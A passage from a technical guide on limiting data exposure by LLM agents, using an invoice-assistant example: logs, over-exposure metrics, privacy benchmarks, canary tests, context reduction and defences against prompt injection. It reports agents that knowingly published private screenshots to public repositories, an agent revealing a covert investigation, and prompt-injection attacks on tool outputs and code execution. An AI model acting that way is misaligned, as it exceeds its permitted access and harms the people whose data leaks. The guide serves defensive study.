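2. Choose the host by name instead of accepting the router's default pool. OpenRouter also has request settings that exclude endpoints without ZDR and providers that may store data. Dragos recommends confirming that such settings really change where requests go.
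3. Plant canaries in test requests, and keep watching them for months.
4. Use a host whose hardware can certify which code is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the customer's software can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and that only the certified code can read it.

Certified code can still contain a flaw. Although NEAR AI uses this kind of hardware, its attacker could observe even requests sent in confidential mode, because the software inside the protected environment had a flaw.

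Buying directly from the model's developer removes the router and any reseller. Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available from an outside service, though a developer can also have a breach. The company gives up the lower prices and the automatic switch to another host during an outage. Running the model on its own machines would avoid the outside host. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. For the invoice assistant, one named host under a direct contract seems reasonable, with the ledger password also kept out of the requests.

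### The operator's own logs

The company has the most control over the copies it makes itself. A full record of each model call helps it investigate a wrong payment, but also copies ledger data into a system that programmers without ledger access may be able to open. If the company uses an outside logging service, it should remove secrets from the records before sending them, because the service will also hold a copy of the context.

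Logs have exposed data in practice. NEAR AI found two customers' API keys in logs during its investigation. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that Cybernews found an exposed 302.ai storage area with more than 144,000 AI chat logs that included personal information. Nobody has confirmed that anyone misused them.

Deleting logs quickly reduces this risk but makes a delayed attack harder to trace, such as the planted bank details that cause a wrong payment three months later. The company could keep two records. The first would hold the full text for perhaps 30 days, and only people with access to the ledger could open it. The second would be kept for a year or more and contain only the time of each call, the tools used, the identifiers of the documents involved, the sources of each memory note and the name of the clerk who approved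 the payment. In June, an investigator could use the second record to find the March email in the mail system. They couldn't see exactly what the model had read, because the full text would have been deleted, so the company might keep that text longer for large payments.

Copies made for testing also need an expiry date. A programmer who saves a week of requests to try out a new model has created a copy that the log's deletion rule doesn't cover, much like Together's samples.

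### Encrypted traffic and shared caches

Someone who can't open any of these copies may still learn a little about their contents. Researchers have shown that a network observer can sometimes infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of its messages, which encryption doesn't hide. They have also found that when a host reuses saved computation across customers, response times can reveal whether someone else recently sent the same text. Hosts can disguise message sizes and give each customer a separate cache, though this makes the service somewhat slower or more expensive. Both leaks usually reveal much less than a stored request, so the company should deal with stored copies first.

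## How to measure over-exposure

Model providers and logging services receive copies of the context whatever the agent does. The agent can also send data to outsiders while carrying out an ordinary request. A company has to test for this, because the task usually succeeds and nobody notices the leak. For example, coding agents published the PixelLeak screenshots without any attacker involved.

Developers had asked their agents to change how a page looked and show colleagues the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a private code review through its website, but has no equivalent for the text commands that agents use. Many agents instead put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them. Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code and a Minesweeper game. The agent recognised that the project was private but created a public repository anyway, because it had found no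 other way to show the reviewers the images.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week and used it to publish over a thousand screenshots and recordings. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the most exact count of affected companies.

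Ordinary checks missed the leaks. In 93% of cases, images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Secret scanners can read text but not screenshots. To find leaks like these, a company has to compare what an agent sent with what the task required, even when the task succeeded.

### The over-exposure formula

Lin and colleagues write their definition of over-exposure as a formula:

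D_OE = (D_trans ∖ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is the part it sent to a third party. D_int is what the user explicitly meant to send, and D_nec is anything else the recipient needs for the task to work. The formula removes D_int and D_nec from D_trans.

Suppose the invoice assistant retrieves a payment record with 12 fields and emails eight of them to an outside auditor. The clerk asked it to send two, the date and the amount. The invoice number is also necessary, because the auditor needs it to match the payment to an invoice. That leaves 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 over-exposed fields, or 62.5% of what the assistant sent. If the assistant had no other use for the nine fields that the auditor didn't need, all nine were excess context, though only five of them leaked.

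The subtraction gives the right count because the eight fields sent included all three permitted ones. If the assistant had left out the amount and still sent eight fields, six would have been over-exposed and the task would have been incomplete.

The formula weights all fields equally, so a card's security code counts as much as a postcode. A reviewer should report which fields leaked as well as how many. Lin and colleagues also count only what the source tool returned in the current task. In a long session, an agent can send something from an earlier result or a memory note, so a reviewer should count everything in the context as retrieved.

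### How AgentRaft looks for over-exposure

AgentRaft, the testing system that Lin and colleagues built, works in three stages:

1. It maps which tools can feed which. Software compares the type of data each tool returns with the type each tool accepts, and a language model removes pairs that make no sense. The result shows every path from a tool that reads the user's data to one that sends data out.
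2. It writes ordinary requests that exercise those paths. For each path, it chooses which fields the user wants to send, and a model then writes a plausible request for them. Because the choice comes before the request, the tester knows exactly what the user intended.
3. It judges each transmitted field. AgentRaft follows the data through every tool call, even if the agent rewords it. Three models then vote on whether leaving out a field would have prevented the agent from fulfilling the request.

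The map makes testing much faster. In one test, AgentRaft found 75 of 76 paths known to over-expose data after 150 attempts, while random requests had found no more than about 20% of them after 300. But AgentRaft had originally discovered those 76 paths itself, so the comparison is little evidence of what it misses. Lin and colleagues don't report what share of all over-exposure AgentRaft finds, because they can't list every request a user might make. They measured its 92.48% precision on four agents they built for the purpose, where manual checks confirmed 295 of the 319 paths it flagged.

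The 32.48% over-exposure rate in the five existing agents is a share of paths, not of requests. AgentRaft tries five requests on each path and counts the path if any of them over-exposes data. The rate per request was lower, at 26.31%, and varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Requests that over-exposed data |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.67% |
| Hermes | 23.43% |
| OpenClaw | 30.62% |
| Gemini CLI | 32.18% |
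| Codex | 33.60% |

All five ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the differences come from their harnesses. The figures don't show how Claude Code or Codex would perform with their makers' own models. The kind of task mattered even more. Over-exposure occurred in 41.83% of requests for social messaging and 4.70% for data analysis. A company can't infer its own rate from either number, so it has to test its agent on its own tasks.

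### Who decides what was necessary

D_nec is the most doubtful term in the formula. Lin and colleagues count a field as necessary only if the task would fail without it. Under this strict rule, a purchase order number that only saves the auditor a search would count as over-exposed, although many clerks would include it.

Two researchers who independently labelled fields under this rule reached an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They followed the same written criteria, so two people from different departments would probably agree less. Voting among three models reduces careless errors, but it can't correct an assumption that all three share. In one test, the individual models each wrongly flagged between 8 and 22 necessary fields, and voting reduced that to four.

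In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a person check 157 items that their benchmark treated as private. The person agreed on 94.3% of them. Some of the disagreements were about what people consider reasonable, which a more accurate judge wouldn't settle. For example, the checker thought hotel staff could use some of a guest's personal preferences to give better service, and that a scholarship committee might properly see an applicant's detailed academic record.

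Whether data is necessary also depends on which tool receives it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tests agents that need private data for one step of a task and then pass it to tools that have no use for it. The invoice assistant needs a supplier's account number to draft a payment, but the calendar tool doesn't need it to arrange a call about that payment.

A measure of over-exposure should also account for the level of detail disclosed. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) gave eleven models a person's profile and a limit on how precisely they could describe one attribute. With a limit of "country", for example, a model could say that someone from San Francisco came from the United States. In 62% of violations, the model made the original detail less specific but still exceeded the limit, for example by answering "California", which a search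 for "San Francisco" would miss. The benchmark tested single answers from models without tools, but an agent that writes emails can make the same mistake.

The company should therefore decide what each recipient may receive, and in how much detail, before it runs any tests. The clerk who does the work knows what the auditor needs, and someone responsible for suppliers' data can object to sharing the rest. If they disagree about one of the five fields in the example, the company should report "four or five over-exposed fields". If they disagree about most of them, the company needs to settle its policy before a measurement will be of much use.

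### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a more systematic way to settle such questions. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from, so no information is private or public in itself. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example that a patient may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see their medical data.

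The theory describes a flow by five features, and changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. Suppose the company's accounts department sends a supplier's payment dates to its auditor:

| Feature | Proper flow | A change that could make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The accounts department | An employee who saw the records by chance |
| Recipient | The auditor | A competing supplier |
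| Data subject | A supplier included in the audit | A supplier outside the audit |
| Information type | Payment dates | The supplier's password for the payment website |
| Transmission principle (the terms of sharing) | In confidence, for the audit | For the auditor to use in marketing |

Contextual integrity also identifies leaks that a company would miss if it tested only for over-exposure, because the over-exposure formula permits anything the user meant to send. If a clerk asks the assistant to send one supplier's prices to another, the assistant can comply without over-exposure. The flow is still improper, because the first supplier shared its prices on other terms.

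### PrivacyBench

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, October 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a benchmark based on this theory. It contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, in which an agent works with a user's email, calendar and notes while new messages and events arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it. The agent never sees this list, but it can complete every task without telling anyone else the fact. A model checks each message or other outgoing action against the list.

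The six models did their tasks well, with average scores from 0.846 to 0.970 out of 1. They avoided leaks in 68.1–89.5% of individual tasks but in only 13.0–52.9% of whole sequences. The gap is roughly what repeated chances would produce. If an agent has a probability s of completing each task without a leak, and tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without one is:

sⁿ

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, s was 0.895 and the average sequence had about six tasks. The formula gives 51%, close to the observed 52.9%. An agent that leaks in one task out of ten will therefore leak something in about half of six-task sequences.

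Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened in tasks that the agent completed. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, an OpenClaw agent had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee. It scheduled the meeting but also revealed a covert investigation to that employee.

These rates are probably higher than a typical office would see, because Staab and colleagues deliberately placed protected facts beside useful ones and made some requests vague. They also used Gemini models to write the scenarios and judge the results, which could favour or penalise some of the models tested.

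### Whether telling a model to be discreet helps

Staab and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the user's privacy and repeated the test with three models:

| Model | Tasks without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% → 88.1% | 51.6% → 50.0% | 0.846 → 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% → 86.3% | 52.9% → 46.5% | 0.970 → 0.969 |
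| Kimi K2 | 68.1% → 70.7% | 13.0% → 16.5% | 0.892 → 0.838 |

Only Kimi K2 improved, and only slightly. Gemini leaked more often with the instruction than without it. Claude leaked about as often either way, but did worse on its tasks with it.

Results were better in a simpler test. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had models answer routine messages, such as a hotel booking request, using a memory that revealed the user's illness, religion or money troubles. A privacy instruction reduced the share of cases in which GPT-6.1-Sol named the sensitive fact from 10.3% to zero. But a second model, acting as the recipient, could still infer the fact in 25.2% of cases, down from 40.8%. For example, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes.

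The two studies' results may differ partly because they test different kinds of information. Models readily treat an illness or a religion as private, but PrivacyBench also includes secrets that are sensitive only in context, such as someone's career plans. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that agents leaked an average of 17.1% of credit card details and 84.7% of personal preferences. An instruction to be discreet may therefore help most with information that models already treat carefully. It is easy to include, but a company should measure its effect before relying on it.

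Any measurement of over-exposure should include task success, because an agent can avoid leaks by sending nothing. *CI-Work* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, found that models that passed on more of the required information also tended to leak more. In *HEAMS* (2026), a test of memory systems, one system gave helpful answers in 94.79% of tasks and leaked private information in 71.74%. The most useful single figure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task without leaking anything.

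### Canaries in each kind of material

A company can test its own agent by planting a different canary in each kind of material and then giving the agent ordinary work. For the invoice assistant, the canaries might be:

| Material | What to plant | Where it might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An invented project name | Replies to suppliers |
| Policy text | An unused rule with an odd limit, such as $1,037 | Explanations of a refusal |
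| Tool descriptions | An invented reference number | Requests for technical support |
| Retrieved data | A fake supplier that gives a 17.3% discount | Emails to other suppliers |
| Tool outputs | A fake account number in an error message | Support requests or payment references |
| Credentials | A fake ledger password that triggers an alarm if someone uses it | Outgoing messages or login attempts |
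| Memory | A note with an invented phone number | Messages in later sessions |

Each canary is unique, so a leaked one can be traced to the material it came from. These canaries show what the agent itself sends on, whereas Dragos used canaries to find out who reads requests at model providers.

The email and payment tools should be imitations that record each action without carrying it out, so that no supplier receives a test message. Before trusting a result that shows no leaks, the reviewer should send one canary out on purpose and confirm that the checks find it, because a broken check would also find no leaks.

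Canaries should resemble real data, since a model may treat a random string differently from a customer's discount. They also shouldn't carry a label such as "confidential". Staab and colleagues left out such labels so that agents had to recognise sensitive facts from context, as they usually would at work.

A search for the exact canary will miss a leak that the agent has reworded. For example, the assistant might tell one supplier that a rival "takes about a sixth off", which a search for "17.3%" would not find. In the *Observable Channels* tests of agent memory, exact matching missed 12 of 100 leaks for this reason. Someone should therefore read a sample of the outgoing messages, or have a model compare their meaning with the planted facts.

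### Scanning the traces

A trace is the full record of a run, with every model request, tool call and result. Secret scanners search traces for text that looks like a key or password. A reviewer can also search for the company's real passwords, because some may not follow a recognisable pattern. The scanner then needs access to those passwords, so it should run where the company already stores them.

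The reviewer should scan requests to the model separately from the agent's outgoing actions, because a database password in a request is excess context, while the same password in an email to a supplier is a leak.

A list of every destination the agents contacted could have revealed the PixelLeak images, which scanning for secrets wouldn't have found. A new public repository is easy to notice in a trace of work on a private project. The company can also run text recognition on outgoing images, but this will miss sensitive pictures that contain no text.

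Examining what an agent did is a much better way to measure over-exposure than asking what it would share. *ToolPrivacyBench* cites earlier work in which models' stated judgements about privacy did not reliably predict their actions.

### Removal tests

Canaries and scans reveal what leaked, but most excess context never leaks during a test. A removal test finds unneeded context by taking one item out and running the same tasks again. If the agent does as well as before, those tasks didn't need the item.

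For the invoice assistant, the reviewer might choose 60 past invoices and record the correct payment for each. The assistant processes the invoices once with its usual context and once without the notes from earlier sessions. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the reviewer should repeat both runs and look for a consistent difference between them.

Several things can make the result misleading:

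- The task may need the item only rarely. Currency rules look unnecessary if all 60 invoices are in dollars, so the sample should include foreign suppliers, disputed bills and other unusual cases.
- Two items may contain the same fact. If an account number is in both the ledger record and the summary, the assistant can manage without either one but not without both. After removing one item successfully, the reviewer should leave it out while testing the next.
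- The item may prevent harm without helping the task. Removing a rule against paying unapproved suppliers won't lower the number of completed payments, so the reviewer has to count broken rules as failures.

The same method can test whether a recipient needs a field. AgentRaft's models only predict the effect of leaving a field out. The company can instead send the auditor only the date, amount and invoice number for a few payments and see whether the auditor asks for more.

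Agents also fetch unneeded material themselves. *GapLeak* (2026) measures this by counting the sensitive sources an agent opens, even if it sends nothing from them and even if the task fails:

SSE = (1/N) × Σ (eᵢ / |H|)

SSE stands for "sensitive-source escalation". N is the number of runs, |H| is the number of sensitive sources available, and eᵢ is how many of them the agent opened in run i. If the invoice assistant can reach four such sources and in three runs opens one, none and two of them, its score is (0.25 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.25. A company could track this score over time to see whether its agent is opening a larger share of the sensitive sources than it used to.

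### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the reviewer gives the assistant 300 different invoices and finds no leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a leak | 95% upper limit on the leak rate |
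|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After 300 runs without a leak, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a month could still have up to about ten leaks a month. If one of the 300 runs leaks, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The table also applies to removal tests. If the assistant pays all 60 invoices correctly with an item removed, the failure rate without that item is probably below 5%.

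The calculation assumes that the checks find every leak. If they find only 88%, as exact matching did in the memory tests, the limit after 300 clean runs is about 1.1%.

It also assumes that runs are independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not. In AgentCIScope, Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in 49.4% of tasks on the first run. If every run had the same chance of leaking, about 97% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs. Only 68.7% did, so some tasks must leak far more readily than others. Ten runs on each of 30 invoices are therefore weaker evidence than one run on each of 300. If leaking depended entirely on the invoice, they would count as only 30 runs, and the limit would be 9.5%. Repeats are still useful for finding leaks that a single run misses. For the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested, the share of tasks with a leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher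 after five runs than after one.

The limit applies only to the conditions the reviewer tested. A new model version, another tool or a different mix of invoices could change the rate, so the company should repeat the test after any such change.

It doesn't apply to an attacker either. The 300 invoices represent ordinary work, while an attacker looks for the unusual message that makes the assistant fail and can change the wording after each attempt. An attacker can also succeed just by sending enough emails. If a hostile email has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, a test with 300 such emails has a 22% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who sends 300 has a 78% chance of causing at least one leak.

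## Showing the agent less

A company can use removal tests to find which items its agent can do without. Keeping those items out of the context protects against mistakes and attacks, because the agent can't pass on text it never received. The cuts below are ordered from changes to a single tool to changes to the agent's whole design.

### Return only the fields the task needs

A ledger search might return 40 fields about a supplier when a payment needs only four: the name, the account number, the payment terms and whether the supplier is approved. The tool's programmer can make it return just those four, but someone has to choose them, and the agent has to make another call if a field it needs is missing. This works well for tools that do the same job every time, but badly for a general file reader, because nobody knows in advance which lines will matter.

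Tool outputs usually contain a lot that can be removed. In the coding and document-search tasks studied in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, agents later used only 27% of the tokens their tools returned. This figure counts a line as used only if the agent later referred to a value in it, so it misses lines that helped the agent rule something out. Predicting what an agent would need was also very hard to automate, so the paper's automatic filter removed little beyond formatting and repeated text, and shortened outputs by 14% on average. A programmer who knows that every payment needs the same four fields can cut much more.

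Software can also trim what the agent sends to a tool. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three older models and found unnecessary private data in 81–88% of their tool calls. Asking the models to protect privacy lowered this to 36–76%. The paper then introduced a filter that compares each call with what the tool needs and removes, generalises, replaces or shortens any data the tool doesn't need. Over 307 calls, the filter reduced the paper's measure of privacy exposure by 81–92%, and every call remained valid. A valid call can still omit something the recipient would have found useful, so a company should also test the finished task.

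### Check access rights before retrieval

This cut removes documents that the user isn't allowed to open. Filtering after the search is easier to build but can lose most of the useful results. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports tests in which this method found every relevant passage in a collection of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a check on which memories can enter a personal assistant's context. Each memory lists the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, and it can enter the context only if everyone in the current conversation is on the list. In 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden memory entered any of 200,000 contexts. Retrieval without the check put forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts.

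The zero result follows almost directly from the design if the lists and identities are correct. Liu's result on usefulness is more informative. The search found 30 percentage points more of the relevant memories that the people present were allowed to see, because forbidden memories no longer took up places in the results. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a similar rule for email that counts everyone copied in as a participant, so an email to one supplier couldn't draw on another supplier's prices.

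*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) warns against writing the check into each tool separately. If the invoice assistant's six tools read eight database tables, programmers could forget the check in up to 48 places, and wherever it is missing, the tool returns other people's data without an error message. The paper recommends putting the check in the database, so that no tool can get around it. This requires changing a live database, which many companies allow only after a formal review.

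The check also depends on accurate permission records. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, describes a test in which a database check reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It also cites another defence that remained vulnerable when 5–10% of document labels were wrong. Limits in the search product can also cause gaps. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* gives a maximum of 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file and warns that the search may not enforce any beyond that. For the most sensitive documents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours a separate index, although the company then has to maintain duplicate systems.

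### Load documents and tool definitions on demand

An agent can start with a list of file names and a tool for finding other tools, then load files and tools as it needs them. In an example from Anthropic, this reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The agent also chose tools more accurately, with Claude Opus 4.5's score rising from 79.5% to 88.1% in the company's internal tests with large tool libraries.

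An agent that is shown less has to search before it can act, which takes time. Anthropic sees less benefit from showing less when there are fewer than ten tools, or when the agent uses all of them in every session. Searching for documents can take even longer. In the harness study's benchmark tasks, searches took up about 43% of the agents' turns. Giving agents an index of the files reduced the number of turns they needed to find the right ones from 8.1 to 5.6 in one set of tasks.

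An agent that loads tools on demand can still reach all of them. If something in an email led the invoice assistant to search for a calendar tool, it could load the vendor's calendar definitions, including the hostile text. The company should disconnect any tools the assistant never needs.

Anthropic's *Manage tool context* also lists prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier work on repeated text. Caching makes that text cheaper but leaves all of it in the context, so a lower bill doesn't mean the agent sees less.

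### Clear old tool results

Clearing suits long sessions in which early results stop mattering. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature where the provider removes the oldest tool results once the context passes a set size and leaves a note in place of each. By default, the agent's tool calls stay, as does earlier reasoning in recent Claude models. If the agent has copied an account number into a later call, the number remains there after the original result is cleared. The harness also keeps the full history and sends it with each request, so clearing doesn't reduce what the provider receives.

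Clearing can increase costs, because the provider has to cache the remaining text again. The harness study gives a formula for the net saving, which for simple clearing comes to:

saving = (p_r × N × Δ) − (p_w × L) − cost of extra calls

Here Δ is the number of tokens removed, L is the number of remaining tokens that must be cached again, and N is the number of calls still to come. p_r and p_w are the prices of reading and writing a cached token. At the study's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, writing costs 25 times as much as reading. If the harness clears 20,000 tokens and leaves 10,000 to cache again, clearing saves money only if the agent makes at least 13 more calls. That number rises if clearing causes extra calls. One method in the study replaced finished stretches of work with short summaries, and the agent made 9% more tool calls because it had to fetch dropped information again.

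Security can justify removing text from the context even when doing so loses money. Removing the 1,000-token error message from the invoice assistant's context would mean caching 31,000 tokens again, which would cost only about 17 cents and keep the ledger password out of later steps. The company would still have to change the password.

### Give sub-agents only their part of the task

Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This works well when a task divides into distinct steps, such as reading an invoice and then checking it against the ledger. It requires extra model calls, and the main agent doesn't see any detail that the summary omits. A free-text summary can also repeat an attacker's instructions.

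Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, describe a stricter design that keeps raw tool output out of the main agent's context:

1. Before the main agent sees a tool's output, it states which fields it will accept, such as a name and an email address.
2. The output goes to a temporary worker agent, which receives neither the user's request nor the earlier conversation.
3. The worker extracts the fields. If it tries to use a tool that could change something, another model first compares that call with the user's request, without seeing the raw output. If the model refuses, the system removes text that looks like instructions and the worker tries again.
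4. The main agent receives the extracted fields, and the system discards the worker's context.

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work, along with hundreds of planted attacks. The table shows results without and with AgentSys:

| Model | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.54% → 64.36% | 30.66% → 0.78% |
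| GPT-4o | 70.86% → 76.68% | 51.68% → 2.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% → 72.68% | 36.90% → 4.08% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% → 84.12% | 7.84% → 1.15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% → 74.87% | 3.79% → 0.28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.15% → 26.40% | 14.11% → 3.45% |

The design made every model much harder to attack. It slightly improved task success only for the two GPT-4o models, though Wen and colleagues emphasise this improvement. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, completed almost ten percentage points fewer tasks, and the attacks the design stopped had seldom worked on that model. The added security could justify this loss for an agent that makes payments, but might not for one that summarises news.

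AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens with GPT-4o-mini (3.25 million, compared with 0.82 million), so the model provider received more even though the main agent saw less.

When an automated attacker refined its attempts against GPT-4o-mini, 2.06% still succeeded overall and 6.94% in banking. A field meant for a name can hold a hostile instruction, and the main agent checks only that the worker's reply is in a valid data format. A company that builds something similar should also check each field's type, length and permitted values. The payment system still has to compare the account number with the ledger.

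### Code execution with MCP

In an ordinary agent, data passes through the model's context on its way from one tool to another. In November 2025, Anthropic described an alternative that it calls "code execution with MCP". Suppose a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce:

1. The harness presents each MCP tool as a function that a program can call, and lists the functions as files in folders.
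2. The model looks through the folders and reads the definitions of the two tools it needs.
3. It writes a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it to Salesforce.
4. The program runs in a sandbox, where the transcript moves from one tool to the other without entering the context.
5. The model receives only what the program prints or returns, such as a confirmation.

With direct tool calls, the model would read the transcript of a two-hour meeting and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic says loading only the necessary definitions reduces token use in its example from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. The same method lets a program search a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and show the model only five of them.

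That example is a favourable case. *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic's documentation for a similar feature on its platform, reports smaller savings. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature reduced billed input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. On τ²-bench, where the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, it raised costs by about 8%. Paying a single invoice is more like τ²-bench, but a month-end check of 500 suppliers would be a good use for code. The feature can't call tools supplied through Anthropic's MCP connector, so the company running the agent would have to define its tools another way.

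How much less the model sees depends on what the program prints. If the model prints a whole record to find out why its code failed, that record enters the context.

**Placeholders for personal details.** The harness can also hide values that the model has to move but doesn't need to read. In Anthropic's example, a program copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce. Before the model sees the data, the harness replaces each name, email address and phone number with a placeholder, such as "EMAIL_1". When a later tool call contains the placeholder, the harness puts the real value back.

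This would work for bank account numbers too, but the model couldn't check whether a hidden number looked wrong. Software that recognises personal details will also miss some and leave them visible. As with brokered keys, hiding a value doesn't prevent its misuse. A manipulated model could send "EMAIL_1" to the wrong recipient, and the harness would fill in the real address unless it had rules on where data may go.

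**Risks of the sandbox.** The company now has to run programs written by a model that may have read an outsider's text. Anthropic notes that this requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared code execution with direct tool calls on ten MCP servers. Code execution used fewer tokens and less time, and usually did the tasks about as well. It did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, because the model had to plan every step in advance and sometimes missed a condition.

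Felendler and colleagues also identified 16 kinds of attack on the code approach and demonstrated four of them. Text from a tool, including an error message, can influence the program the model writes next. In one test, a tool returned false data, the program passed it on correctly, and the agent reported success with the wrong answer. A sandbox can't prevent this because the program did nothing forbidden, so the company also has to check the program, its tool calls and its results.

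Data kept out of the context still exists in the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the company's hosted sandbox has no internet access, which blocks some ways data could leak. But Anthropic keeps the sandbox's data for up to 30 days, and the tool isn't eligible for zero data retention. A company that needs stricter retention limits would have to run its own sandbox.

### The invoice assistant's reduced context

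The invoice assistant had 32,000 tokens in its context when it was about to draft a payment. Here is each item again with the cuts applied. The counts are still illustrative.

| Item | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with payment rules | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Definitions of 6 email, ledger and payment tools | 6,000 | 6,000 | None, since most sessions use all six |
| Definitions of 14 chat and calendar tools | 14,000 | 500 | A search tool loads them on demand |
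| Date and clerk's details | 300 | 300 | None |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 700 | 0 | The harness loads only notes about this supplier, and there are none |
| Clerk's request | 50 | 50 | None |
| Summary of this morning's earlier invoices | 1,500 | 0 | Each invoice gets a new session |
| Current invoice | 2,450 | 150 | A sub-agent reads the email and returns six fields |
| This supplier's record | 800 | 200 | The ledger returns four fields |
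| Other suppliers' records | 2,200 | 0 | The search uses the supplier's exact number |
| Error message with a database password | 1,000 | 50 | The tool returns an error code |
| Total | 32,000 | 10,250 | 68% less |

The main agent now sees 150 tokens of text that suppliers and other people who email the company can influence, down from 4,650. It sees 200 tokens of highly sensitive material, down from 5,500, and those 200 are all about the supplier the company is paying. The sub-agent still reads the whole email. If its instructions take 500 tokens, the two agents' contexts would total 13,200 tokens. The sub-agent should have no access to the ledger and no way to send messages, so that hostile text in the email can affect only the six fields.

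One of these cuts removes too much, because it leaves only six fields for the supplier's name, invoice number, date, amount, currency and account number. Suppose the company has paid invoice 1041 and then receives a new invoice that says, "This replaces invoice 1041, which we sent in error." The sub-agent has no field for that sentence, so the assistant pays the new invoice too. A simple check for duplicates wouldn't find the problem because the new invoice has a different number.

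A removal test could easily miss this. If one invoice in 100 contains such a note, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none. The company could add a seventh field that says whether the invoice mentions a replacement, credit or dispute, and send any that do to the clerk. That takes perhaps 20 more tokens and some of the clerk's time. A hostile email might still cause the sub-agent to answer "no", so the clerk should also be able to open the original before approving a payment.

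### Whether capable agents need broad context

The replaced invoice illustrates a general objection to minimising context: nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and a capable model may notice a connection that the developer didn't expect. Anthropic makes part of the same argument. It expects developers to give better models more freedom, with less human curation, and warns that aggressive summarising can lose details whose importance appears only later. GPT-5.1's results with AgentSys and the harness study also support the objection. The combined methods in the harness study reduced costs to 77% and accuracy to 97% of their original levels.

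Irrelevant context also lowers performance. Agents chose tools better when they saw fewer definitions, and Liu's search found more useful memories after the forbidden ones were removed. The expense-itemising agent that Lodha and colleagues tested did better when a short summary replaced old results. GPT-4o-mini had mixed results with AgentSys. Tasks with more than three tool calls contributed 24.58 percentage points to its overall success rate, up from 19.08, while shorter tasks contributed 39.78, down from 44.46. Keeping raw output away from the main agent seems to have helped most when a lot of it would have accumulated.

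In most of this evidence, agents' performance fell little, and often improved, when developers removed material from outside the task, such as unused tools and other people's records. Performance fell more when developers hid the contents of documents that the agent had to work on. A company should therefore strictly limit material from outside the task, but test carefully before trimming the documents the agent works on.

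Some tasks need broader access than paying an invoice does. A programmer investigating an unfamiliar bug can't say beforehand which files the agent will need, so the agent should be able to search the whole project and load what it finds. It doesn't need the customer database or the payment system, so the company can leave both disconnected.

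## Limiting what an exposed or misled agent can do

Even after a company cuts back what its invoice assistant is shown, the assistant still has to read invoices that anyone can send, and it has a supplier's account number in its context when it drafts a payment. The company can reduce the remaining risk by choosing a model that is hard to mislead and by using ordinary software to limit the harm a misled model can do.

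### Training models to rank instructions

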